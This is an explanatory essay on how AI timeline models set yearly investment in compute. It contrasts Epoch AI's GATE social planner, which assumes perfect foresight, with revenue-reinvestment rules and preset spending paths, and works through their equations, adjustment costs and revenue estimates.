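# Investment in AI Timeline Models: Investor Foresight or Reinvested Revenue

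## Why a timeline model needs a rule for investment

An AI timeline model is a quantitative forecast of when artificial intelligence will be able to do most of the work that people now do. The oldest ones were simple. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with an estimate of the speed of the human brain and predicted human-level AI in 2010, a date he later moved to 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which presents a recent model, also reviews those that followed Moravec's. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system. Tom Davidson's 2023 model and GATE, a 2025 model from the research group Epoch AI, kept that approach and added a feedback loop in which AI that can do some of the work speeds up the development of better AI.

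A forecaster who only extends a trend in computer speed can leave out spending. Once a model includes people who buy chips and pay researchers, the modeller has to specify how much they spend each year. The investment rule sets this amount, and modellers have chosen very different rules.

### From money to automation

The economic models mostly work the same way. Money buys chips and the buildings and power supply they need, and it pays for research into better chips and algorithms. According to *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025), NVIDIA's H100, a leading chip at the time, cost about $30,000 and performed around 10^15 operations a second, so a dollar bought capacity for roughly 10^18 operations a year. Large installations cost more per chip because they also need cooling, networking and staff.

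Spending on long-lived assets, such as data centres and the chips inside them, is called capital expenditure, or capex. A developer that rents its chips may have little capex of its own, while the cloud company that owns them has a lot.

Chips and algorithms together give effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it:

C = Q × S

Here Q is the number of operations the chips can perform in a year, and S is how much each operation is worth compared with a base year. If researchers find a method that reaches the same result with half the operations, S doubles, and so does C, without anyone buying a chip. Studies that Epoch AI drew on found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved every 9 to 16 months. A better algorithm improves every chip already in place, while a better chip design helps only those who buy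 new chips. Chips also age, and GATE's stock of them loses about 30% a year, so an economy that stopped buying chips would soon have less computing power.

AI developers use effective compute both to train larger models, which widens the range of tasks that AI can do, and to run more copies of those models, which increases how much of each task gets done. The modeller chooses the amount of training compute at which AI can do every task on the list (full automation) and a curve for how the range of tasks grows before that point. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Davidson's best guess was that AI that could do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could readily do 20% of them.

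Automating tasks adds to the supply of labour, which raises output. The yearly value of the world's output is gross world product (GWP), currently somewhat above $100 trillion. Some of the extra output can go into more chips and research, which can automate more tasks. Epoch AI calls this an automation feedback loop.

None of this contains a date. The chain relates amounts of money to amounts of automation, and the calendar enters only with yearly spending. A rough calculation shows how much hangs on it. Suppose that the gap is Davidson's factor of 10,000, and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, one of the estimates that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected. The computation that goes into the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*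 (2026). If that continues, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and closes the gap in about three and a half years. If training compute doubles each year instead, the gap takes about five years, and if it stands still, more than eight. The technology is the same in all three cases. (The calculation is kind to the slow case, since algorithmic progress also runs on paid researchers and on chips for their experiments. On the other side, some of the fivefold growth comes from cheaper chips, and would survive a freeze in spending.)

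### Three ways to fix the spending

Under one family of rules, a forward-looking agent chooses the whole path of spending that gives the best result over time. In GATE this agent is a social planner, an imagined single decision maker who allocates all the world's resources for the welfare of a representative household. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, which makes the potential gain from AI very large. The planner therefore invests long before AI has earned enough to cover the spending. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reported that the model's best investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of GWP. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project was a commitment of $500 billion. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), the agent is instead a profit-maximising firm. Exponentially growing training budgets can be profitable for such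 a firm as long as efficiency, such as that of hardware, also keeps growing exponentially and training data do not run short. If hardware stops improving, the model implies that firms are already raising their training budgets faster than profit would justify.

Reinvestment rules tie AI spending to AI revenue already earned or about to be earned, so better AI has to sell before it can pay for its successor. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop of this kind, in which AI raises output and output finances more compute. A 1% rise in output adds 1% to the compute that people install each year, where output can mean a country's GDP or the revenue of a single AI firm. Investment in this loop does not depend on expectations about the future. Such rules are appealing because investors do seem to care about sales. *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may cut back sharply if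 their investments fail to bring in revenue, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) says compute will keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify it. A forum post, *Finance and AI Timelines*, concludes that progress will be slower if the cash has to come from a company's own growth and not from outside investors.

In the remaining family of models, the modeller sets the spending path in advance. It may continue the recent growth rate, perhaps with a slowdown, or speed up once AI passes some threshold, as Davidson assumed. Preset paths are easy to check against data and need no theory of investors, but without one they cannot explain why spending should continue if AI disappoints. Readers can easily confuse a preset revenue trend with a reinvestment rule. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes a forecast that takes the roughly $20 billion a year that leading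 AI companies earned in 2025, multiplies it by 4.1 every year and reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. That forecast uses revenue to gauge progress and has no rule for how the revenue is spent.

### Four assumptions that usually come bundled

It is tempting to describe the dispute between these rules as one about foresight, with far-sighted investors on one side and short-sighted ones on the other. But a model like GATE and a reinvestment model differ in several respects at once, and a simple expression helps to pull them apart. In any year,

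spending = min(W, R + X, P)

where W is what the investor would like to spend, R is the investor's own income, X is what outsiders will supply, and P is what builders and chipmakers can deliver. Whichever of the three is smallest sets the pace.

The investor's beliefs about the future go into W. In GATE's basic version, the planner has perfect foresight. It knows the whole future path of technology and returns, including how much effective compute each further step of automation will take. An optional setting replaces this certainty with several possible paths and a probability for each. A modeller can drop perfect foresight and still have the investor look ahead, since an investor can plan carefully with an uncertain forecast.

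W also depends on whose benefits the investor counts. The planner counts every gain to the household, while a company counts only what it can charge for. If AI helps to cure a disease, patients and drug companies will keep much of the value, even if the AI company foresaw the cure. GATE accounts for part of this difference with a parameter called the research wedge, which covers the gap between what AI research returns to society and what the investor counts.

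A company can also borrow against future income, which here includes selling shares and signing long contracts. GATE's planner cannot spend next year's output, because each year's consumption and investment have to fit within what the world produces that year. But it can divert any amount from current consumption to investment, regardless of what AI earns. A real company has to persuade someone to provide the resources, and some have succeeded. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic's stock-market filing lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, about eleven times a year's revenue at the company's current rate.

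Engineering limits how fast suppliers can build, and money only partly helps. *GATE* gives 1.6 to 2.2 years as the time a chip factory takes from the start of construction to production. The model uses adjustment costs, extra costs that rise with the speed of expansion, rather than a hard ceiling P, so a planner in a hurry gets less and less for each dollar. Supplier delays had a small effect on Microsoft's spending in October 2026, when it lowered its planned capex for the year by $5 billion, to $170 billion. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, attributes the cut to late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Microsoft's businesses were still bringing in more cash than it spent, and demand for its cloud was growing quickly.

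Suppose a firm has $1 billion a year left after its running costs. It is certain that in five years each dollar invested in data centres will earn ten dollars of profit, and the data centres take so long to build that work has to start now. At an interest rate of 10%, ten dollars in five years is worth about six today, so the firm would gladly spend many billions at once. But nobody else shares its certainty, and nobody will lend to it or buy its shares, so it spends $1 billion a year. Someone who plots the firm's spending against its income will see the two move together and may well conclude that it ignores future profits when it decides how much to invest. If the firm found a lender, its spending would jump in the first year, even though its beliefs had not changed.

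So foresight and revenue-limited spending can coexist. The firm without credit puts the whole billion into data centres and pays no dividend because of its foresight, but foresight does not set the amount. Conversely, a firm with easy credit and no particular view of the future can spend far beyond its revenue by copying its rivals.

Real companies mix these cases. In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was hard to imagine that AI would not bring in trillions of dollars of revenue before 2030. But he would not order $1 trillion a year of computing for 2027, because the company would go bankrupt if revenue came to $800 billion or if growth arrived a year late. Uncertainty and debt together therefore limit how much he orders. He added that the world could not produce enough computing to fill still larger orders. He also said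 that AI companies without revenue would be unable to raise money. If so, R and X are not independent, because a dollar of sales can be spent and also makes lenders more willing to lend. A reinvestment rule might then describe spending fairly well even where most of the cash comes from outside.

### Which revenue?

"AI revenue" has at least three meanings, and a reinvestment rule can pass or fail a test depending on which one the tester picks.

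The narrowest is the sales of AI developers, the companies that train the leading models and sell access to them. These figures usually come as run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Such figures can be far off. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gave OpenAI's run rate as $50 billion. Adding Anthropic's $81 billion at the end of that month brings the combined run rate to about $130 billion a year, or about $33 billion a quarter.

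A wider measure is the AI sales of cloud companies, which rent out computing power and models to developers and other customers. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese round-up of company results, lists third-quarter revenue for the three largest clouds: $46 billion at Amazon, about $33 billion at Microsoft's Azure and about $31 billion at Google. The total of $110 billion is only an upper limit on AI sales, because it includes ordinary storage and business computing.

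The widest is the total cash flow of the companies that build data centres, whatever they earn it from. Meta sells hardly any computing power, but its businesses, mostly advertising, brought in about $32.8 billion of cash in the quarter, against capex of $34.9 billion. Its free cash flow, the difference between the two, was slightly negative.

Set these beside the more than $210 billion of capex that Fitzgerald counted for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the same quarter. Capex was more than six times the sales of the two developers and nearly twice the sales of the three clouds. Over the twelve months to September, however, the four companies together still had $62 billion of free cash flow, so their combined businesses had covered the building, if by a much thinner margin than the $209 billion of a year earlier. (Not all of the capex is for AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for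 $51 billion of the company's $79 billion.)

The three measures overlap, so adding them up would count some dollars more than once. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how cloud companies invest in AI developers, which then spend the money on computing from those same companies. If a cloud company puts $10 billion into a developer and the developer spends it all on that company's servers, the cloud division reports $10 billion of sales, though no outside customer has paid anything. A reinvestment rule that used those sales as its input would count investment as the income that justifies investment.

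Chip sales raise the same difficulty more directly. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) prefers NVIDIA's revenue to other series for judging how fast AI is growing, because the company publishes quarterly accounts and sells to nearly everyone who builds data centres. That is a sensible choice for measuring growth, but NVIDIA's revenue is largely the data-centre builders' capex, so a rule that used it to set their spending would be circular.

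## The case for foresight: how GATE chooses investment

GATE does not include revenue, so it avoids the problem of deciding which revenue to count. The model tracks quantities of goods, chips and labour, without prices, wages or interest rates. Its social planner invests output in AI only for the consumption that people will gain from it, whether soon or decades later. According to *GATE*, Epoch AI chose a planner partly to keep the computation manageable and partly because a model of competing companies would have needed arbitrary assumptions about how the markets for computing and ideas work.

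### The planner's problem

The planner looks for the plan that gives a representative household the most welfare over all future years:

V = ∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × u(c) dt, with u(c) = (c^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person in year t, and u(c) is the welfare the household gets from it. By default the discount rate β is 5% a year and population growth g is 0.25%. The parameter η is 1.45 and measures how quickly extra consumption comes to add less welfare as people get richer.

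With these values, the discount rate makes welfare ten years away count for 62% as much as welfare today, and welfare twenty years away for 39%. This is a low rate by business standards. An investor who wanted a 10% annual return would count money ten years away for 39% as much as money today.

η matters at least as much. Someone ten times as rich gets about a twenty-eighth as much from an extra dollar. This works against early investment, since the people who make the sacrifice are much poorer than the people who enjoy the result.

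Each year the planner splits output among consumption, ordinary capital (such as factories and houses), computing hardware, hardware research and software research. The planner also splits effective compute between training AI and running it, and assigns workers to tasks. AI can work only on tasks that an existing model can do.

AI raises consumption by adding to labour. With the default values, output is

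Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

where K is ordinary capital, A is a constant, and T is effective labour, the combined work of people and AI across all tasks. GATE treats tasks as complements, so a glut of one is a poor substitute for a shortage of another. Partial automation still pays. Suppose that AI could do unlimited work on 30% of tasks, and that all the workers moved to the other 70%. By the model's formula, effective labour would be about 2.5 times what it is without AI. With half of the tasks automated it would be nearly 6 times, and with 90% about 350 times.

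### What the money buys

By default, full automation in GATE becomes possible when the largest training run reaches 10^36.5 operations of effective compute, a figure from Cotra's 2020 report. Letting a model compute for longer while it works can reduce the training required by a factor of at most about 300. The run itself therefore has to reach about 10^34 operations, 200 million times the largest run at the start of 2025. The share of tasks that AI can do stays at 10% at first, then rises by about 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in effective compute.

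Training compute was growing about fourfold a year in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. If that continued and software kept improving by 70% a year, the run would reach 10^34 in about ten years. But the hardware a dollar buys improves by only 27.5% a year in GATE's starting conditions, so most of the fourfold growth would have to come from larger budgets. Spending that triples every year is 59,000 times as high after a decade, so the planner has to choose a level of investment that the world can afford.

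Four laws of motion connect this year's spending to next year's resources:

change in K = k − 0.065 K

change in Q = q H − 0.3 Q

growth rate of H = θ_H × H^(−φ_H) × R_H^0.14 × Λ_H

growth rate of S = θ_S × S^(−φ_S) × R_S^0.14 × Λ_S

The first equation is the usual one for ordinary capital, in which investment k adds to the stock and 6.5% of the stock wears out each year. The second does the same for the stock of compute Q, which loses 30% a year. Investment in compute is q, and H is hardware efficiency (operations a year per dollar), which applies only to new purchases.

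The other two describe progress in hardware efficiency H and software efficiency S. It depends on research spending, R_H or R_S, with strongly diminishing returns. Because of the exponent 0.14, doubling a research budget raises the growth rate by only a tenth, and a hundredfold increase does not quite double it. The terms with φ slow progress down as the easier ideas run out. The factor Λ starts at 1 and falls to zero as efficiency nears a limit, which Epoch AI puts at 100,000 times today's level for hardware and, in the documentation, 10,000 times for software. (The constants θ fit the equations to recent growth rates.)

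The planner spends a lot on software research despite poor returns, because the initial spending is so small. Epoch AI estimates that it was $5 billion a year at the beginning of 2025. A budget a hundred times larger would still be less than half a percent of gross world product, and it would nearly double the speed of progress.

### The price of speed

Adjustment costs come as a surcharge on both k and q. With the default settings, the full costs are

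for ordinary capital: k + k² / (2K)

for compute: (Q / 8H) × [(1 + 2qH / Q)^4 − 1]

The first formula is quadratic, which is standard in economics. The second rises with the fourth power. Epoch AI chose the steeper form because chip production depends on a long chain of specialised suppliers that are hard to expand, though the exponent itself is a judgement within a range of 3 to 5. These are the costs per unit that the two formulas imply, compared with the cost of expanding very slowly:

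| New capacity in a year, as a share of the existing stock | Ordinary capital | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.25 times | 3.75 times |
| 100% | 1.5 times | 10 times |
| 200% | 2 times | 39 times |

(The documentation says that an economy which invests 100% of its capital stock in a year loses around 70% of the money. By the formula it loses 27%, so the 70% looks like the part that survives.)

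A planner who invests very quickly therefore gets much less computing per dollar. Epoch AI's documentation puts the computing available for running AI at the start of 2025 at 10^28 operations a year, which would cost $10 billion if every chip sold at the price of a single one. If that is the initial stock, spending $200 billion in a year, roughly what the large AI companies invested in 2024, adds 1.3 times the stock. Spending $11 trillion, or 10% of GWP, adds 4.3 times the stock, so 55 times the money buys only 3.4 times the chips. The starting values are rough, and Epoch AI allows for a tenfold error in the stock either way, but even with a stock ten times larger, 55 times the money would buy only 4.3 times the chips.

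The adjustment costs are a reason to start building at once, though they can also be a reason to wait. Tripling the compute stock in one year costs 78 times what the stock is worth, while tripling it in two equal yearly steps costs about 14 times (ignoring wear). A planner who knows that the world will need a huge amount of computing in ten years therefore begins building now to avoid a much more expensive rush later.

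GATE's planner has reasons to buy chips early, although there is also a good argument for waiting. Five years after purchase, only about a fifth of a batch of chips is still useful, and a dollar by then buys more than three times as much hardware. Someone who wants operations in 2030 therefore gets about fifteen times as many per dollar by buying then instead of in 2025. But training accumulates, so computation used to train a model in 2025 still counts in 2030, when most of the chips are no longer useful. A larger stock of chips also makes the next expansion cheaper, because the surcharge depends on new capacity relative to existing capacity. And some of the benefits arrive early, because AI can do some tasks long before it can do all of them.

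### How a computer finds the plan

GATE is too complicated to solve with pen and paper. Epoch AI's program works in one-year steps, each with five free choices: four for the shares of output and one for the split between training and running AI. Simple formulas then assign workers and the compute for running AI to particular tasks.

The program starts with a guess at all the choices for 160 years, which amount to 800 numbers. It simulates the world economy under that guess and adds up the household's discounted welfare. Then it works out how a small change in each number would affect the total, adjusts all 800 slightly to raise it, and simulates again. This method is called gradient descent. The program stops when further changes barely raise the total or when it has run for a set number of rounds. Users normally see only the first 80 years. The remaining years are included so that the planner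 does not act as if the world ended in year 80.

Investment in GATE reflects perfect foresight because the program adjusts investment in 2025 and consumption in 2060 together, in the same simulated history. The value of a dollar invested in 2025 therefore fully includes anything it makes possible in 2060.

A search of this kind can settle on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall. Epoch AI therefore compares the result with a much simpler plan that makes one set of choices for each stage of automation. If the simple plan gives more welfare, the search has failed. The documentation warns that results still become unreliable for some settings.

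### What a year is worth

According to Potlogea and Ho, the planner spends early because reaching full automation sooner is valuable. For a more mathematical version of this argument, they refer to a 2024 calculation by Sevilla and colleagues.

Suppose full automation is ten years away, and an extra effort now would make it nine. AI would then spend one more year doing all the work that people are currently paid $50 trillion a year to do. At a discount rate of 5%, $50 trillion in ten years is worth about $31 trillion today, so the world gains if the extra effort costs less than that. Even an investor who could collect only a tenth of the benefit should be willing to pay $3 trillion, six times the commitment to Stargate. If automation is twenty years away and the discount rate is 10%, the full benefit is still worth more than $7 trillion today.

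Wages are a fairly cautious measure here. In GATE's production function, doubling effective labour with the same capital raises output by 57%, or about $63 trillion a year. The calculation also leaves out the growth after automation, which would all come a year earlier too.

Still, the value of bringing full automation forward by one year is not enough to justify spending $25 trillion in 2025, because the planner would have to keep spending after that. Ten years at that rate would cost about $200 trillion in present value. Counting wages alone, the programme would pay for itself if it brought full automation forward by about eight years, say from 2043 to 2035. Whether the spending could achieve this depends on the model's laws of motion and on how much compute full automation requires.

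GATE's planner would ask households for a large but limited sacrifice, because it adds up welfare rather than dollars, and η makes extra consumption add less welfare as people get richer. With today's consumption set at 1, a year at 10 gives 1.43 more units of welfare than a year at 1, or 0.89 after ten years of discounting. A year at 0.75 gives 0.31 fewer units than a year at 1. The household would therefore accept nearly three years of consuming a quarter less to get tenfold consumption one year sooner. Even getting unlimited consumption a year sooner would justify only four and a half years of that reduction.

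### The default run

In *GATE* as Epoch AI announced it in March 2025, the planner immediately invests 20% of world output in AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho reported a figure of $25 trillion, which is 24% of world output. By comparison, the world saves about 27% of its output for all purposes. Investment in computing alone may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time, and the planner takes much of it from ordinary capital investment. By the autumn of 2026, four of the largest data-centre builders were together spending at a rate of about $850 billion a year, a thirtieth of the $25 trillion that the planner spends in 2025.

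The jump happens in the first year because Epoch AI's adjustment costs penalise fast growth of the stock but don't link this year's investment to last year's. A real company would have to find staff, sites and suppliers before it could spend a hundred times more than the year before.

In the default run, GWP grows by 23% in 2027. On a base of $110 trillion, that adds $25 trillion of output in one year, compared with about $3 trillion at the usual growth rate of 3%. Potlogea and Ho report that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, while growth above 30% requires roughly 50% to 70%. The default run therefore seems to have AI able to do about a third of all economically useful tasks, including physical ones, within about three years of the start. The planner thus sees a return well before full automation. Much of the case for spending $25 trillion in 2025 depends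 on what happens before 2030, which is the easiest part of the model to doubt.

According to Epoch AI's announcement, even conservative assumptions about research give the world enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, or by about 2045. This is the closest available estimate to a date for full automation, which neither the paper nor the documentation gives. According to the documentation, the model probably predicts badly around full automation and afterwards. For example, all training in GATE stops at that point, because its only purpose is to extend AI to tasks that people still do.

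### Underinvestment or a bad model

Potlogea and Ho call the figure of 23% growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely". In a podcast episode about GATE, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance at about one in a thousand. Benzell pointed out that output would have to rise that fast on average across every sector, including mining by hand and cleaning.

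The investment figure is harder to dismiss because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. Someone can accept that the world was never going to invest $25 trillion in 2025 and still think that it should have. Potlogea and Ho take the result as at least modest evidence that the world spends too little on AI, to be weighed against the harm that AI development may do. They add that if the result is even nearly right, AI investment is too low, not too high as talk of a bubble implies.

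But Potlogea and Ho also ask why nobody invests such sums, and do not find a satisfying answer. Switching on the research wedge hardly changes the planner's first-year spending. Adding uncertainty about how far automation can go lowers it to about 15% of GWP, still far above anything observed. Investors may also expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, or fear that physical work will be expensive to automate. Or they may dislike bets with unknown odds, assume that the future will resemble the past, or follow the crowd. Potlogea and Ho also accept that GATE may be wrong in important ways that investors can see.

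These explanations have very different consequences for timelines. If investors are too timid, the model could be about right on the technology, and automation would come much sooner if they invested more. If investors can see that the model is wrong, for instance because AI needs robots as well as chips before it can do physical work, more money would bring automation forward by less than GATE implies. The size of the gap does not help to show which explanation is right.

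### Can a model that misses 2025 say anything about 2035?

The best argument for foresight is that the alternatives describe investors' habits, which can change. Under a rule fitted to the past few years, AI spending might rise in step with AI sales. Investors formed that habit when AI could do a small share of the world's work. If they came to expect full automation within five years, they would probably drop it, and the rule would fail just when forecasters needed it most. (Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who applied it to government policy in the 1970s.) A planner chooses spending based on the returns, so spending adjusts when the returns change. This also lets GATE users study the effects of a tax on AI hardware or a cap on training runs.

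A model with foresight also provides a standard for judging whether investment is too high or too low. A reinvestment rule sets spending at whatever sales allow, with no basis for judging that amount.

One objection is that an error in early spending affects every later date. The date of full automation depends on effective compute built up year after year, so a model whose spending is many times too high in its first year has too much compute in its second. Epoch AI's documentation explains that early investment differs from today's because the program solves for the best allocation, but that does not make the dates any more usable.

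However, a fiftyfold error in investment need not put the timeline off by decades. With the starting values used above, spending $200 billion a year roughly doubles the compute stock in 2025, while spending $11 trillion multiplies it by five. Companies that kept doubling their stock each year would reach the planner's level about sixteen months later. The gap would grow if the planner kept outspending the companies, and this calculation ignores research.

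The assumption of perfect foresight causes a deeper problem than the size of the first year's budget. GATE's planner knows exactly how much training compute full automation requires, so it invests with more confidence than anyone should have. Epoch AI itself puts the figure anywhere between 10^33 and 10^41 operations, a 100-million-fold range, and names it among the parameters that matter most. Benzell and Fradkin direct much of their criticism at the link between compute and automation. They think Epoch AI took great care over how money becomes compute but much less over how compute becomes automated work, where the shape of the curve is more or less made up. They also object that GATE uses a single number for how well any task can replace any other, so trimming hedges can replace driving buses as well as it can replace any other task.

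Epoch AI replies that GATE was never meant to supply dates. The documentation describes the results as conditional forecasts, which hold only if the assumptions do, and not as Epoch AI's own predictions. Potlogea and Ho emphasize the general pattern, which holds even under quite pessimistic assumptions. With the research wedge, uncertain investors and workers who cannot change tasks all included, growth still reaches 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and becomes explosive around full automation. They were reluctant to keep adding obstacles until the numbers looked normal, because that would amount to choosing the answer in advance. They also note omissions on both sides. The model has no slow adoption of new technology and no robots, but also no progress outside AI and no AI that rapidly improves its own software.

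This is a reasonable defence of the claim that AI could be worth far more investment than it gets, but it does not support using the model to predict an arrival year. Epoch AI has also become less confident in the headline figure of $25 trillion. Its later newsletter, *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, calls that result dubious and says that GATE does not very explicitly represent delays that must happen in sequence, such as building a chip factory before filling a data centre.

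Adjusting the settings until the model matched actual spending in 2025 would not be enough either, because different adjustments could produce the same match. A modeller could make the household less patient, make the planner doubt that most tasks can be automated, or raise the compute that full automation requires. All three would lower the first year's investment, but their later forecasts would differ. A planner who merely had doubts would spend heavily as soon as AI passed the point where the planner had thought it might stop, and full automation could follow within years. If the compute requirement were a thousand times higher, full automation would stay far off however confident investors became.

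## The case for revenue: how a reinvestment rule works

With a reinvestment rule, a modeller can start from AI companies' sales instead of guessing what investors believe. The rule starts from actual spending and needs only a few numbers, so it avoids GATE's $25 trillion jump in the first year. But it requires a stable relation between compute and sales, which nobody has measured well.

### Building the rule

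The simplest version has three equations:

I = s × R

R = k × C^γ

C = E × I

Here I is yearly spending on AI, R is yearly AI revenue and s is the share of revenue that goes into AI. C is the effective compute that the spending buys, and E is the amount of effective compute per dollar, which rises as chips and algorithms improve. The constant k sets the scale. (This version treats compute as something that companies rent by the year, so no chips carry over.)

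The result depends mostly on the exponent γ, which sets how fast revenue grows with effective compute. With γ at 0.3, ten times as much effective compute brings in twice the revenue, and with γ at 0.4 it brings in 2.5 times. One reason to expect a value below 1 is that AI gets cheaper as it becomes more plentiful. According to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), the company cut the price of one of its models by 80% in July 2026. After a cut that size, customers have to buy five times as much to bring in the same revenue as before.

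Putting the second and third equations into the first gives

I = s × k × (E × I)^γ

and solving for I gives

I = (s × k)^(1/(1 − γ)) × E^(γ/(1 − γ))

If s and k stay constant, only E moves spending. The growth rate of spending is therefore

g_I = γ × g_E / (1 − γ)

where g_E is the growth rate of hardware and software efficiency together. These are continuous growth rates, so in yearly multiples the formula becomes a power. If efficiency rises fourfold in a year, spending rises by a factor of 4^(γ/(1 − γ)).

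Fourfold is a reasonable round number. Of the estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the lower ones for the leading companies are around threefold a year. GATE's starting conditions add 27.5% a year for hardware, which makes 3.8. At that pace the rule gives:

| γ | Growth in spending and revenue, per year | Growth in effective compute, per year |
|---|---|---|
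| 0.2 | 1.4 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.3 | 1.8 times | 7.2 times |
| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 0.6 | 8 times | 32 times |

The figures in the table are very sensitive to γ because higher revenue funds more spending, which raises revenue again. Suppose γ is 0.4, companies spend this year what last year's revenue allows, and spending has so far been flat. Efficiency then starts to rise fourfold a year. In the first year, revenue grows by a factor of 4^0.4, or 1.74. In the second, companies have 1.74 times as much to spend and get four times as much for each dollar, so revenue grows by a factor of 2.17. The factor is 2.37 in the third year and 2.46 in the fourth, and it settles at 2.52.

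All of that growth depends on chips and algorithms becoming more efficient. If they stopped improving, spending under the rule would level off, because buying more compute at the same price would bring in too little extra revenue to pay for further increases.

Spending can still grow quickly under this rule. *GATE* sets initial spending on compute at $200 billion a year by default. If spending then grows 2.5 times a year, it passes $11 trillion, or 10% of gross world product, in a little over four years, and exceeds today's entire world output before the end of the seventh. With γ at 0.3, it takes nearly seven years to reach $11 trillion. Spending cannot exceed world output, so revenue must eventually become less responsive to compute.

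### How large is γ?

Figures from OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, allow a rough estimate. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) reports that the company's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025 (AI companies often measure data centres by the electricity they draw). Over the same years, annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Capacity grew 9.5 times in two years and revenue about ten times.

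If useful work per gigawatt also quadrupled every year, effective compute grew by a factor of about 150, and γ is 0.46. Industry-wide figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite give nearly the same value. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year and the revenue of AI companies about threefold. With algorithms improving threefold a year, γ is 0.48.

Anthropic, whose revenue grew tenfold a year from 2023 to 2025, does not fit as easily. If its compute had only tripled each year, γ would be above 0.9. But a single company can grow by taking customers from its rivals, which an industry as a whole cannot do.

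These estimates rest on three annual figures from one company, which are too few to separate the effect of compute from other things that raised sales, such as word of mouth and new products. The true γ could well be lower. Causation also runs both ways, since revenue pays for compute. Friar believes that more compute would have brought in customers faster, but a company raising money for data centres has good reason to argue that.

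The rule's match with recent growth is also not evidence for it. If efficiency improves 13-fold a year, as the highest estimate would imply, OpenAI's figures give a γ of only 0.31, and the formula again gives spending growth of about 3.2 times a year. Whenever revenue and compute capacity have grown at the same rate, the formula returns that rate if γ is estimated from those figures. Using a γ of 0.3 or 0.4 with fourfold efficiency gains therefore amounts to forecasting that growth will slow.

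### The share, the delay and the case where γ reaches 1

Raising s, the share of revenue that companies invest, increases spending but not its long-run growth rate. With γ at 0.4, doubling s eventually makes spending 3.2 times as high as it would otherwise have been, because the extra compute earns extra revenue. Companies then reach any given level of spending fifteen months sooner, and spending again grows by a factor of 2.5 each year.

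A payment delay has the opposite effect. If companies can spend only last year's revenue, I in year t equals s times R in year t − 1. I and R still grow at the same steady rate, and the formula for g_I does not change. But each year of delay shifts the path later by 1/(1 − γ) years, so with γ at 0.4, a one-year delay puts spending twenty months behind.

A burst of outside money fades for the same reason. Suppose investors pay for ten times the usual spending in a single year. With γ at 0.4 and a one-year delay, spending is 2.5 times its normal path the year after, then 1.45 times, then 1.16 times. (Chips that last several years, and lasting discoveries from the research, would stretch this out.)

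When γ reaches 1, the denominator in the formula is zero, so there is no steady growth rate. Revenue is then proportional to effective compute, and with a one-year delay spending is multiplied each year by s × k × E. This factor rises fourfold a year. If spending doubles in one year, it grows eightfold in the next and 32-fold in the one after. The share s now affects growth, which it did not before. If s × k × E starts below 1, spending shrinks until efficiency has improved enough to raise the factor above 1.

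Something outside the rule has to stop this growth. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) models companies that reinvest a share of their operating profit and pay out the rest. In the model, the price of computing equipment rises with the volume of orders worldwide, so past some point more money mainly raises prices. Amodei said in his February interview that compute cannot outgrow the economy forever, because compute was growing threefold a year while even an economy full of AI might grow only 10 to 20% a year.

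### Why revenue might limit a far-sighted company

A company that foresees large profits still can't spend more than its revenue if nobody will lend to it. Both lenders and the company have good reasons to limit its borrowing.

An AI developer that asks for $100 billion knows more about its next model than the bank does, and it would sound confident whatever it knew. Sales give the bank evidence that is hard to fake. Friar writes that OpenAI itself commits capital in stages as demand appears, and the company later listed usage, revenue, customer commitments and technical milestones among the evidence it uses to decide. Both texts also serve to reassure investors, so they are better evidence of what investors want to hear than of how OpenAI decides.

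Even a lender who believes the forecast may not be able to collect. A developer's most valuable assets are its researchers, who can leave, and its models, which rivals may overtake within months. The lender can seize the chips, but they lose value quickly. Economists call the part of future profit that a borrower can credibly promise its pledgeable income, and it leads to a reinvestment rule almost directly. Let N be the cash a company has left after running costs, and let p be the pledgeable income, in today's money, from each dollar invested. Outsiders will supply up to p × I, so

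I = N + p × I, and therefore I = N / (1 − p)

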